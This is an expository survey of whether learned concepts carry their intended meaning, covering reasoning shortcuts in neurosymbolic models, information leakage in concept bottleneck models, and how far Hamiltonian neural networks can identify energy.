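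They also proved that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, it has no non-deterministic ones either, so every model that fits perfectly has the intended semantics. Deterministic shortcuts always treat the same true concepts in the same way, and they can be counted, at least in small tasks. Non-deterministic shortcuts can spread probability over several concepts, for example by giving an image of a 3 probability 0.5 of being a 1 and 0.5 of being a 5. The theorem requires that each image determine its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It also requires a rule layer that gains nothing by spreading probability over concepts that lead to different answers.

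Like the identifiability theorems for independent variables, this result concerns models that have reached the best possible fit. It doesn't guarantee that training will achieve that fit.

### Right answers and wrong digits

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models on two tasks that use the same kind of images. One asks for the sum of two digits, which provably leaves no shortcuts when the same classifier reads both images. The other asks only whether the sum is odd or even. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers renamed each model's outputs to match the true digits as well as possible. The table shows average accuracy over five random starts:

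| Model | Rule | Sum: answers | Sum: digits | Odd or even: answers | Odd or even: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 98% | 99% | 99% | 47% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned | 98% | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 96% | 98% | 94% | 20% |
| Self-explainable network | Learned | 97% | 84% | 99% | 53% |

The comparison is convincing because so little changes between the two tasks. The models could clearly learn to recognise the digits, and mostly did when the answers required it. When the answers didn't require it, even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start, recognised fewer than half of the digits. We would expect accuracy near 20% from a network that uses only two of its ten outputs, since it can be right about at most two digits. The learned rules were also poor, doing about as well as guessing when the researchers gave them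 the true digits.

The result was similar for computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. All three models tested had an F1 score of 0.99 on the answers, but none scored above 0.25 on concepts such as shape and colour. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

A biased version of the odd-or-even task shows what happens when such a model is given a kind of input missing from its training data. The training data included every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can fit these data by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. Two even or two odd digits give 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, a value that never occurs in training.

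With no extra supervision, a concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.01 on the new kind. Training its rule layer directly on true digits and their answers changed neither score. Labelling all the digits raised the score on new pairs only to 0.40, because the network could then recognise the digits but still had the wrong rule. Doing both raised it to 0.97.

### When only one reading fits but training misses it

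Removing every shortcut from a task may still not be enough. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained models on a task called MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4. At first there are four kinds of pair: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These settle 0 and 1, but images of 2, 3 and 4 could be read as 2, 3, 4, as 3, 2, 3 or as 4, 1, 2. The researchers then added more pairs. The table gives the number of readings left and the percentage of digits that three systems got right:

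| Pairs added | Readings left | NeurASP | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 41.0 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 91.5 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1 | 99.5 | 19.1 | 0.2 |

NeurASP's first score, 41.0%, is about what a network would get by recognising 0 and 1 and misreading the rest. Adding the pair 0 + 2 should have been enough to correct this, because it determines 2, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4. Yet NeurASP did not improve until it had more pairs. A second version, which listed every valid digit pair instead of using the addition rule, reached 97.4% with just 0 + 2 added. The two versions are logically equivalent, so how people write a rule can affect whether training finds the only correct solution.

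Takemura and Inoue attribute the other systems' low scores to difficulty escaping their initial shortcuts. This explanation doesn't fit DeepProbLog's score of 0.2%. All three valid readings get 0 and 1 right, so a network that had learned any of them would score around 40% or more. Something else must have gone wrong in training, especially since DeepProbLog did very well on ordinary addition in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments.

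Another of their experiments shows how a model can satisfy a rule without using it. The researchers removed every label for the digit 6 and replaced them with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can obey this rule by never outputting "9" for an upside-down image. With Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty for breaking the rule, the network avoided "9" on all the upside-down 6s in the test but recognised none of the 6s the right way up. With NeurASP, it avoided "9" on 98.8% of the upside-down 6s and also recognised no 6s.

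Two methods did learn the digit: DeepStochLog recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and the researchers' own method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, recognised 92.3%. But DeepStochLog never got more than 1% of the digits right on MNIST-Half, where NeurASP did so well. Only the matrix method did reasonably well on both tasks, though it began at 41.1% on MNIST-Half. Choosing a different system may therefore help with one kind of shortcut and not another.

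### What each remedy adds

Remedies are easier to compare by asking what each one adds to the training answers. The next table applies four of them to the first digit example, in which the pairs 0 + 1 and 2 + 3 left four readings:

| Remedy | What it adds | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a 0 and a 2 | A direct link between images and concepts | 1 |
| A second task: which digit is smaller? | Another rule that uses the same concepts | 1 |
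| Prototypes of 0 and 2 | Typical examples, and the assumption that similar images share a concept | 1, if the assumption holds |
| Reconstruction | A requirement that the model can redraw the image from its concepts | 4 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and Bortolotti and colleagues found that they improved every measure. But labelling only a few concepts can help very little. In the biased odd-or-even task, a concept bottleneck model given labels for two of the ten digits got 21% of digits right, about the same as without labels. If the labels cover only 3 and 4, for example, the network can satisfy them by classifying every odd digit as 3 and every even digit as 4.

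It therefore matters which images people label. Takemura and colleagues suggest labelling the image on which the remaining readings disagree most. In the digit example, after adding the pair of 1 and 2, a label for any one digit would determine all four. Before adding that pair, two labels would be enough only if one was for 0 or 1 and the other for 2 or 3, because labelling both 0 and 1 would leave 2 and 3 ambiguous.

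A second task can replace labels if its rule treats the confused concepts differently. Asking which digit is smaller works because swapping the digits reverses the answer. The ambulance's rule would be a suitable second task for the driving network if people used it in training rather than adding it afterwards. Fitting several tasks perfectly is equivalent to fitting one task that combines all their rules. It is hard to find enough tasks that share the same concepts and distinguish between them.

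Models that use prototypes need fewer labels. They store typical examples of each concept and compare new images with them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed a neuro-symbolic version in 2025, intended to make models rely on the right evidence. How well this works should depend on whether images that the network represents similarly share a concept. A few examples each of pedestrians and traffic lights might help a lot, because the two look very different. They may help less with handwritten digits, because a 4 can look a lot like a 9.

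Reconstruction gives a network no information about which name belongs to which concept. It can stop the network from merging all the odd digits into one concept, because that concept wouldn't contain enough information to redraw a 3 rather than a 7. But a network that has swapped 2 and 3 can still redraw both perfectly. Entropy maximisation, which pushes a network to use all its concepts about equally often, also fails to prevent swaps. Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.

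Bortolotti and colleagues tried all three on the odd-or-even task. None improved the accuracy of the concepts or the learned rule, even in combination. With contrastive learning, the network merged fewer digits and so used more of its outputs, but it still matched those outputs to the wrong digits.

All of these experiments already had one helpful restriction: they applied the same classifier to each image separately. Marconato and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a task in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. There are 15 deterministic shortcuts if a network processes both bits together, but if the same classifier processes each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

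Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) give a simple test for whether correct answers are enough to learn the right concepts with a shared classifier. The test uses two copies of the same concept as input and checks whether different concepts give different answers. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 are all different, but the odd-or-even task fails because these sums are all even. If a task passes, models with few wrong answers must also have few wrong concepts, but the guarantee is fairly loose. For pairs, the bound on concept errors grows with the square root of the error rate on answers, so a model with 1% of its answers wrong could have around 10% of its concepts wrong, or some multiple of that.

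### From digits to deployed models

In digit tasks, researchers know the true concept behind every image and can list every reading that fits. They can also change one thing at a time, as in the comparison between the sum and the odd-or-even question. A deployed driving system could be highly accurate with either right or wrong concepts, and nobody would have a complete list of the alternatives.

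The experiments show that shortcuts can happen under ordinary training, even with a correct rule and plenty of clean data. They provide much less evidence of how often shortcuts happen elsewhere, because many of these benchmarks were designed to allow them. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency in real applications is hard to gauge. Takemura and Inoue caution that their findings come from digit images and may not extend to more complex settings.

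Some of the assumptions are also less plausible on a real road. The theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues requires the image to determine the concepts, but a parked van can hide a pedestrian. It also assumes a fixed list of concepts that determines the answer, but a driver might stop for a dog that isn't on the list. Many networks have no explicit rule or named concepts, so there may be no agreed set of readings to count.

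Other differences could make shortcuts less likely. The counts are based on the assumption that the network can learn any assignment of concepts to images, and they don't show which one training is most likely to produce. A network already trained on millions of captioned photographs may start out with separate representations of people and traffic lights. That would make it easier to keep them apart while training the network to stop the car, though this training still wouldn't penalise giving them the wrong names.

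Engineers can test for a particular mix-up without counting every reading. They could show the driving network some scenes with a pedestrian and no traffic light, and others with a red light and no pedestrian, and check which output responds. This needs only a few labelled images, but someone has to suspect the mix-up first.

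## Tests of whether the named units of concept bottleneck models carry what they name

Concept bottleneck models are usually trained with labels for every concept, which does much to prevent reasoning shortcuts such as confusing pedestrians with red lights. But a unit can predict its concept correctly and still carry other information, which the rest of the model may use to produce its answer.

### Concepts first, then the answer

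*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that ordinary networks had surpassed in accuracy. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee x-rays. Its first part turns the x-ray into ten numbers for features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Its second part computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. Another uses 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify a bird as one of 200 species.

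They trained these models in three ways. This table gives the results for birds, with an ordinary network for comparison:

| Training | What the second part learns from | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | The first part's predictions, after its training ends | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | The first part's predictions, while both parts train | 19.9% | 3.1% |
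| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The last figure comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attributes from the ordinary network's activations. Joint training adds the error on the answer to λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a fixed coefficient. On the knee task, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

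The design's main attraction is that people can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can set that unit to zero, and the second part will recompute the grade. This changes the model's estimate without assuming anything about what causes arthritis. Swelling might predict the disease well without causing it, and correcting the "swelling" unit could still make the grade more accurate.

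Koh and colleagues acknowledge that corrections make sense only if the units match the true concepts. They judge the match by how accurately the units predict concepts in new images, which is a weaker check than it seems.

### A unit that is right about wings

Suppose a unit named "has wings" outputs 0.99 for every eagle, 0.90 for every penguin and 0.05 for every seal. If we count anything above 0.5 as a yes, the unit is always right. It also has a perfect AUC, which is the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher output than a random example without it (guessing gives 0.5). But the second part of the model can still tell eagles from penguins by checking whether the output is above 0.95. This extra information is called leakage, and if eagles and penguins are equally common, it amounts to one bit for each winged animal.

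The explanation for an answer of "eagle" might then be that the animal has wings, which can't be the reason, since penguins have them too. Correcting the unit to its true value can also make a right answer wrong. If someone confirms that a penguin has wings by setting the unit to 1, the output is now above the threshold, and the model's answer changes from "penguin" to "eagle".

Joint training can allow this kind of leakage with very little added loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, an output of 0.90 for a winged animal gives a loss of 0.105, and an output of 0.99 gives 0.010. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for birds, so lowering the output for penguins from 0.99 to 0.90 would add only about 0.001 to the total loss. Distinguishing two equally likely species can reduce the total by up to 0.69. Independent training removes this benefit, because the second part is trained only on zeros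 and ones and cannot learn to use a cut at 0.95.

### The warnings of 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) examined which pixels most influenced each unit. These pixels were consistently outside the part of the image the concept describes, even for concepts as local as the shape of a bird's bill. The bird labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues had cleaned them by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled "black wings", even if its wings were out of view. When the wings are out of view, a network can predict that label only from the rest of the bird.

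Margeloiu and colleagues blamed the extra information on joint training and suggested training the concept units without reference to the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that units trained this way can still carry extra information. They trained two units, "is 4" and "is 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze the units and trained a second network to judge from their outputs whether each digit was odd or even. The correct label for both concepts was "no" on every image, so a network given only those labels would have been right 50% of the time, but the second network was right 69% of the time.

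The "is 4" unit leaks information about other digits because its output depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, so the unit's outputs for the two can differ even when it correctly classifies both as "not 4". The unit's outputs closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. Concepts defined by meaningless random boundaries leaked information in the same way, and leakage grew with the number of random concepts.

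Another of their experiments left a concept out. Three independent quantities could each be positive or negative, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. Someone who knows only the first two signs knows the answer when they agree but has to guess when they differ. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are uncertain in this way, so a random "yes" case and a random "no" case tie a quarter of the time. Since a tie counts as half a success, the best possible AUC from the first two signs alone is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A jointly trained model with units for only those two signs scored 0.999. Each of its two units predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

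Mahinpei and colleagues also added a spare unit for the missing concept, but the spare unit did not reliably learn it and the named units still leaked. Making the units uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either.

Rounding each unit's output to 0 or 1 removes most of its room to carry extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded outputs and fell to about 50%, as it should, with rounded ones. Models with rounded outputs, called hard bottlenecks, can still carry extra information in their mistakes. If a hard "has wings" unit wrongly outputs 0 for every penguin, it distinguishes penguins from eagles as well as the unrounded unit did.

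### Measuring the extra information

The wings example suggests a measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c is the true concepts, ĉ is the units' outputs and H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Among the winged animals, knowing that an animal has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty between eagle and penguin. Knowing the unit's exact output as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

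Nobody knows these uncertainties exactly in practice, so the researchers estimate them by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the outputs together. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimate usually fell as the true leakage fell, but how smoothly it fell depended on the type of classifier, the number of examples and the noise. Some estimates were negative, which the true leakage cannot be, because extra information cannot increase the average uncertainty.

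Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score each unit separately. They take the information that the unit's output gives about the answer, subtract the information that the true concept gives, and divide by the total uncertainty in the answer. Negative results count as zero. A second score measures how much more information the units' outputs give about one another than the true concepts give about one another.

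In one comparison using computer-drawn shapes, two models identified every concept and every answer correctly and differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. When the units' outputs were replaced with the true values, the model with λ = 0.1 still got everything right, but the model with λ = 0.01 was right only about a third of the time. The leakage scores clearly separated the two models. Across eight datasets, the score for information about the answer had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the damage done by substituting true values.

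Leakage grew when training put little weight on the concepts. It also grew in 14 of 15 types of model when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the part that computes the answer from the concepts was too simple to do so.

None of these scores can replace an accuracy check. Suppose the units for "black wings" and "red wings" each respond to the other's colour. Together, the two units contain the same information as the true concepts, so Makonnen and colleagues' formula gives zero leakage. Parisini and colleagues' score for single units would detect the swap only if one colour were more informative about the species than the other.

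Training can also include a measure of leakage. The models in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) predict each concept from its unit, as usual, and also predict the unit from the concept. For a winged animal in the example, the best prediction of the unit is 0.945, halfway between the outputs for eagles and penguins. Penalising the remaining error pushes the two outputs together, which removes the extra bit.

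### Concepts labelled by another model

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the concepts. Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many recent methods get labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. The label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM) trains its units to reproduce scores from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "yellow beak". *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses Grounding DINO, a network that searches an image for a described object and draws a box around it.

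Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared these methods with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the dataset's own labels. To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. Starting with the first concept and adding one at a time, they trained two simple classifiers at each step to predict the answer, one from the concepts' true values and the other from the units' outputs for the same concepts. The leakage score is the average amount by which the classifiers trained on outputs did better, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

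| Task | Source of concept labels | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill among drawn shapes | Supplied with the data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP, in LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Judge the gender of a celebrity | Supplied with the data | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | CLIP, in LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
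| Name the species of a bird | Supplied with the data | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP, in LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

LF-CBM was nearly as good as the ordinary model at finding the red pill, though its units indicated colours and shapes very poorly. On celebrities, both methods gave better answers than the ordinary model but had worse concepts. The absolute AUC figures are puzzling because guessing should give about 0.5, so the differences between models are safer to rely on.

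On the bird data, a unit can score close to zero for leakage even if it does not respond to its concept. LF-CBM has almost no measured leakage, yet its units match the named attributes far less well than the ordinary model's do. In the standard version of the data, the true attributes determine the species, so no other set of numbers can predict the species much better.

The quality of the labels explains some of the differences. On birds, 97% of the attributes that Grounding DINO assigned were correct, and it found 90% of those present. The corresponding figures for CLIP were 53% and 58%. On the drawn shapes, both of CLIP's figures were only about 30%. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial images were too unlike CLIP's training images.

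### Random words and shuffled labels

A stricter test replaces the concept names with random words. CLIP can score an image against any words, whether "yellow beak" or words that have nothing to do with birds. If a model built on random words is as accurate as one built on the real names, the accuracy of the model with real names is not evidence that the names matter.

There is a good mathematical reason to expect this when the list of concepts is long. A linear second part can recover a network's summary of an image from meaningless "concepts" that mix the numbers in that summary, just as a model could recover age and hair colour from two scores that each mixed them. This works even when the summary has hundreds of numbers, as long as there are at least as many concepts as numbers and the concept values are unrounded.

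Debole and colleagues, citing *VLG-CBM*, suggest that a large vocabulary lets a model keep information about the answer even when the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful. Their results fit this. When they limited every method to the 112 real bird attributes, the methods based on foundation models scored lower than in their original publications, which used up to ten thousand phrases.

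Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the concept names but gave each training image the complete set of concept labels from another image chosen at random. The labels kept the same frequencies and combinations but no longer described the images. Park then retrained four types of model to sort photographs into 100 categories using 892 concepts. If a model depends on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to 1%, the level of guessing.

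| Model | Accuracy with real labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Park's latent-class model | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Hard bottleneck | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| LF-CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The first three models pass zeros and ones to the second part, but LF-CBM passes unrounded values. Fitting LF-CBM's units to shuffled scores presumably makes them similar to the meaningless concepts above, and 892 of those are enough to preserve most of the information that the underlying network extracts from the image.

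LF-CBM normally discards any unit that doesn't reproduce CLIP's scores well enough. With shuffled labels, this check would have discarded every unit, so Park had to switch it off to run the test. The experiment therefore shows that LF-CBM's accuracy does not depend on the meaning of its concepts, but it doesn't show that the units are meaningless when the check is on.

A fall to 1% shows that the model needs labels that belong to the images, and that leakage alone can't produce the answer. But the test can't detect swapped names, because swapping them would leave every accuracy in the table the same.

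### What a correction tests

Substituting true concept values at test time doesn't require retraining. In the same experiments, the hard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when Park set every concept to its true value. LF-CBM's accuracy fell, dropping from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 substitutions on a simpler task with ten categories. The model in the wings example failed similarly when someone set its unit to 1.

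The "true" concept labels for these photographs came from CLIP, so they may not be correct. The units also normally output unrounded scores, so there is no obvious way to set one to "yes". Park used the unit's average output over training images with the same label. This removes all the variation between those images, so some of LF-CBM's decline may come from the crude substitution.

In most bottleneck models, correcting one concept leaves the estimates of the others unchanged. In Park's own model, a correction also changes the estimates of related concepts. The model assumes a set of hidden profiles, each a typical combination of concepts, such as a bird that is black all over. Learning that a bird has a black crown makes the black profile more likely, which raises the estimated chance of a black throat. After five corrections, the model identified 96.9% of birds correctly, compared with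 76.8% for a hard bottleneck. When a simulated user gave wrong answers 20% of the time, a version of the model that allowed for mistakes averaged 93.7% accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections, while no other model averaged more than 84.0%.

These gains are useful to someone identifying birds, but much of the improvement comes from the person, who supplies five facts about a bird from a list that determines its species. A correction also overwrites whatever the unit had computed, so a rise in accuracy shows that the second part of the model uses the true value well, but not what the unit carried before.

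Parisini and colleagues therefore treat the test as one-sided. If accuracy falls after corrections, the units are leaking, but they may also be leaking if it rises. They found an example in concept embedding models, which store two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the list that matches the correct value. Training often includes such corrections, and the model can learn to put more information about the answer into the list that the correct value will select. Confirming that a bird has a black wing would then improve the answer partly by giving the second part of the model a better description of the whole bird. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets.

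### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. The argument starts from the fact that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because concepts are expensive to label and people can't foresee every concept that a future task will need. If the list omits "scales", for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts will be bad at recognising reptiles, however well it learns those concepts.

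A model with little leakage can lose a lot of accuracy when its concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and trained an independent model, which has very little leakage. It classified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a hybrid model with the same 22 named units plus 500 unnamed ones reached 73.3%. One argument is that, because people expect a model to be accurate, it must have some way to use information that the concept list leaves out.

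The proposal is to allow only "benign" leakage, which has to meet two conditions:

1. The extra information, R, makes up for what the concepts lack. Formally, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the image, C the true concepts and Y the answer.
2. Whatever each concept contributes to the answer sits in a known place, so that a person can change it without disturbing the extra information.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. Besides its usual answer, the model computes a second answer with every named unit set to its true value, and training penalises errors in both. In the wings example, setting the unit to 1 for both eagles and penguins would make the cut at 0.95 useless, so the model could keep the penalty low only by storing the difference between the species elsewhere. Minimising this term provably achieves the first condition if corrections leave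 the extra information intact and the second part is flexible enough.

Nothing guarantees the second condition, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to favour it, because reading a concept from the unit where its true value appears is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. The correction experiments are consistent with this. Several leaky models gained nothing from corrections with the short list of bird attributes, but improved steadily when the extra term was added. The hybrid model outperformed the independent one throughout.

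Espinosa Zarlenga also challenges critics to define what they mean by calling leaky models less interpretable. The hybrid model does well by the usual measures. Its named units had an average AUC of 93.7%, against 93.9% for the independent model. The second part of each model is linear, so its weights show which units matter most for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

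The last step of the argument is that a partial explanation is still useful. If the list of concepts is incomplete, explanations of a model without leakage can include only the same 22 concepts, and the model will be wrong much more often.

### Does the remedy keep the meaning?

The defence is convincing about accuracy and corrections, but it is harder to tell whether the named units keep their meaning, because two of the measures can't detect the problem. The "has wings" unit had a perfect AUC while leaking a full bit, so an AUC of 93.7% doesn't rule out leakage in the hybrid's named units. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of the 500 unnamed units, which could be large even if each weight is small. That effect must be considerable, because the hybrid classified about 26% more of the birds correctly than the model without those units.

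To test the remedy separately from ordinary concept training, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in a network with no concept training and applied only the new term. Correcting those units then improved the network's answers, as it would in a concept bottleneck model. Without corrections, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

That is well above guessing, even though nobody trained these units to predict concepts, but well below the 93.7% of the hybrid model, which did have concept training. The gap makes sense because the new term replaces a unit's output with the true value, so it can't directly penalise a wrong output. It trains the second part of the model to use true values, which only indirectly pushes the first part to produce them. The remedy therefore makes a model respond well to corrections, but keeping the units accurate still depends mostly on the concept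 labels.

The remedy also needs spare units to hold the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga tried it on animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes. In models with no spare units, each correction overwrote some of the leaked information, and accuracy fell with the first corrections.

A better test of the hybrid model would be to apply Parisini and colleagues' leakage score to the 22 named units alone. Shuffling the concept labels would not show whether those units leak, because the 500 unnamed units could probably keep the model accurate even if the named ones had no leakage.

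Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from incomplete concept lists. If the concepts can't predict the answer and no more labels are available, they say, the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may encode signs of spread in the "grade" unit. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

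This danger depends on where the extra information is. If it is inside the "grade" unit, the doctor can't separate it from the grade. If it is in unnamed units and the second part of the model is linear, the doctor can calculate how much of the recommendation came from those units, and can distrust the recommendation if most of it did.

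## Networks that must obey mechanics, and learned thermometers

Concept bottleneck models are trained on examples in which someone has labelled each concept. A Hamiltonian neural network also has a named part, an output called energy, but it is trained without energy labels. The main reason for calling the output energy is that it must obey a law of mechanics.

### One number that drives the motion

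In the 19th century William Hamilton rewrote mechanics so that a single quantity, H, determines how a system moves. For an object with position q and momentum p (mass times velocity), Hamilton's equations are

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here dq/dt is how fast the position changes, and ∂H/∂p is how steeply H rises as p increases with q fixed. For a mass on a spring, in convenient units, H is the kinetic energy p²/2 plus the potential energy q²/2. The equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so the mass moves in the direction of its momentum while the spring pulls it back towards the centre.

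In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) trained a network to learn H. The network takes q and p and outputs one number, and a program computes the slopes of that number with respect to q and p to predict the motion. Training compares the predicted rates of change with the observed ones.

H cannot change along the predicted motion. Its rate of change is ∂H/∂q × dq/dt + ∂H/∂p × dp/dt, and substituting Hamilton's equations gives ∂H/∂q × ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p × ∂H/∂q = 0. This is true of any H, including one computed with random weights, so conserving its own H is not evidence that the network has learned about energy.

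Conservation can still make simulations better. Greydanus and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary one that outputs the rates of change directly. They measured the error on test data, then simulated the motion further and measured the error in the true total energy. All the errors in this table are multiplied by 1,000:

| System | Test error, ordinary | Test error, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
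|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Simulated pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Pendulum on video | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

The real pendulum had a little friction, so its energy slowly fell and the Hamiltonian network's constraint that energy is conserved was slightly false. The network kept the energy roughly constant anyway and fitted the data worse than the ordinary network did, but it avoided the ordinary network's much larger drift.

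### Is the number energy?

If the network receives the true positions and momenta, any two functions H and G that predict the same motion have the same slopes everywhere, so they differ only by a constant. H is therefore identifiable up to an added constant, which is harmless because physicists already choose the zero of energy by convention.

This argument works only where there are data. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) points out that the observations cannot distinguish two versions of H whose difference has zero slope wherever the trajectories go. Suppose the training data show a pendulum swinging gently or spinning all the way round, with nothing in between. The added constant could differ between the two regions, so the learned H would not give the energy needed to get from one kind of motion to the other.

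The scale of H is also open if the network has to learn its own coordinates, as it does from video. Let a and b be any two numbers except zero, and define new coordinates and a new H, called K:

Q = aq, P = bp and K(Q, P) = ab × H(Q/a, P/b)

Hamilton's equations still hold:

∂K/∂P = ab × (1/b) × ∂H/∂p = a × dq/dt = dQ/dt

−∂K/∂Q = −ab × (1/a) × ∂H/∂q = b × dp/dt = dP/dt

For example, two frictionless pendulums of the same length swing identically even if one has a bob twice as heavy. The heavier one has twice the momentum and twice the energy, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 2. You can't tell from a film of the swinging which values are right. Choosing a = −1 and b = 1 reverses the sign of the energy, so the learned "energy" is greatest when the pendulum hangs still.

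In *On Learning Hamiltonian Systems from Data*, Bertalan, Dietrich and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pendulum films. They expected to recover the original system only up to an arbitrary scale and a change of coordinates that preserves Hamilton's equations. Such a change can even swap position and momentum, since Q = p and P = −q also satisfy the equations. Greydanus and colleagues, for their own pendulum films, added a penalty that ties p to the change in q between frames. This stops the network from rescaling q and p independently, but it can still double both, which multiplies H by four.

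For a mass on a spring, the learned energy can differ from the true energy H by more than a scale factor. The network could multiply both q and p by 1 + 2H. Because H stays constant during each motion, the new coordinates Q and P still satisfy dQ/dt = P and dP/dt = −Q, and the new energy is (Q² + P²)/2 = H(1 + 2H)². Motions with energies of 1 and 2 then get energies of 9 and 50, which preserves their order but makes their ratio more than five instead of two. Such a learned energy is not even on an interval scale, because the relative sizes of the gaps between energies can change too.

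Requiring only that a learned quantity be conserved, without Hamilton's equations, is an even weaker constraint. If the energy H is constant, so is any function of H, such as H². A planet's orbit also conserves angular momentum, which is not a function of energy. With the true coordinates, Hamilton's equations rule out H² because its slopes are 2H times too steep, so a mass on a spring with an energy of 2 would move four times too fast.

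| What people know or supply | What can still change |
|---|---|
| True positions and momenta, with no gaps in the data | An added constant |
| True positions and velocities of one object of unknown mass | An added constant and the scale |
| Video only | An added constant, the scale, the sign and the coordinates, and sometimes the relative sizes of the gaps between energies |
| Only that the quantity is conserved | Almost anything that depends only on conserved quantities |

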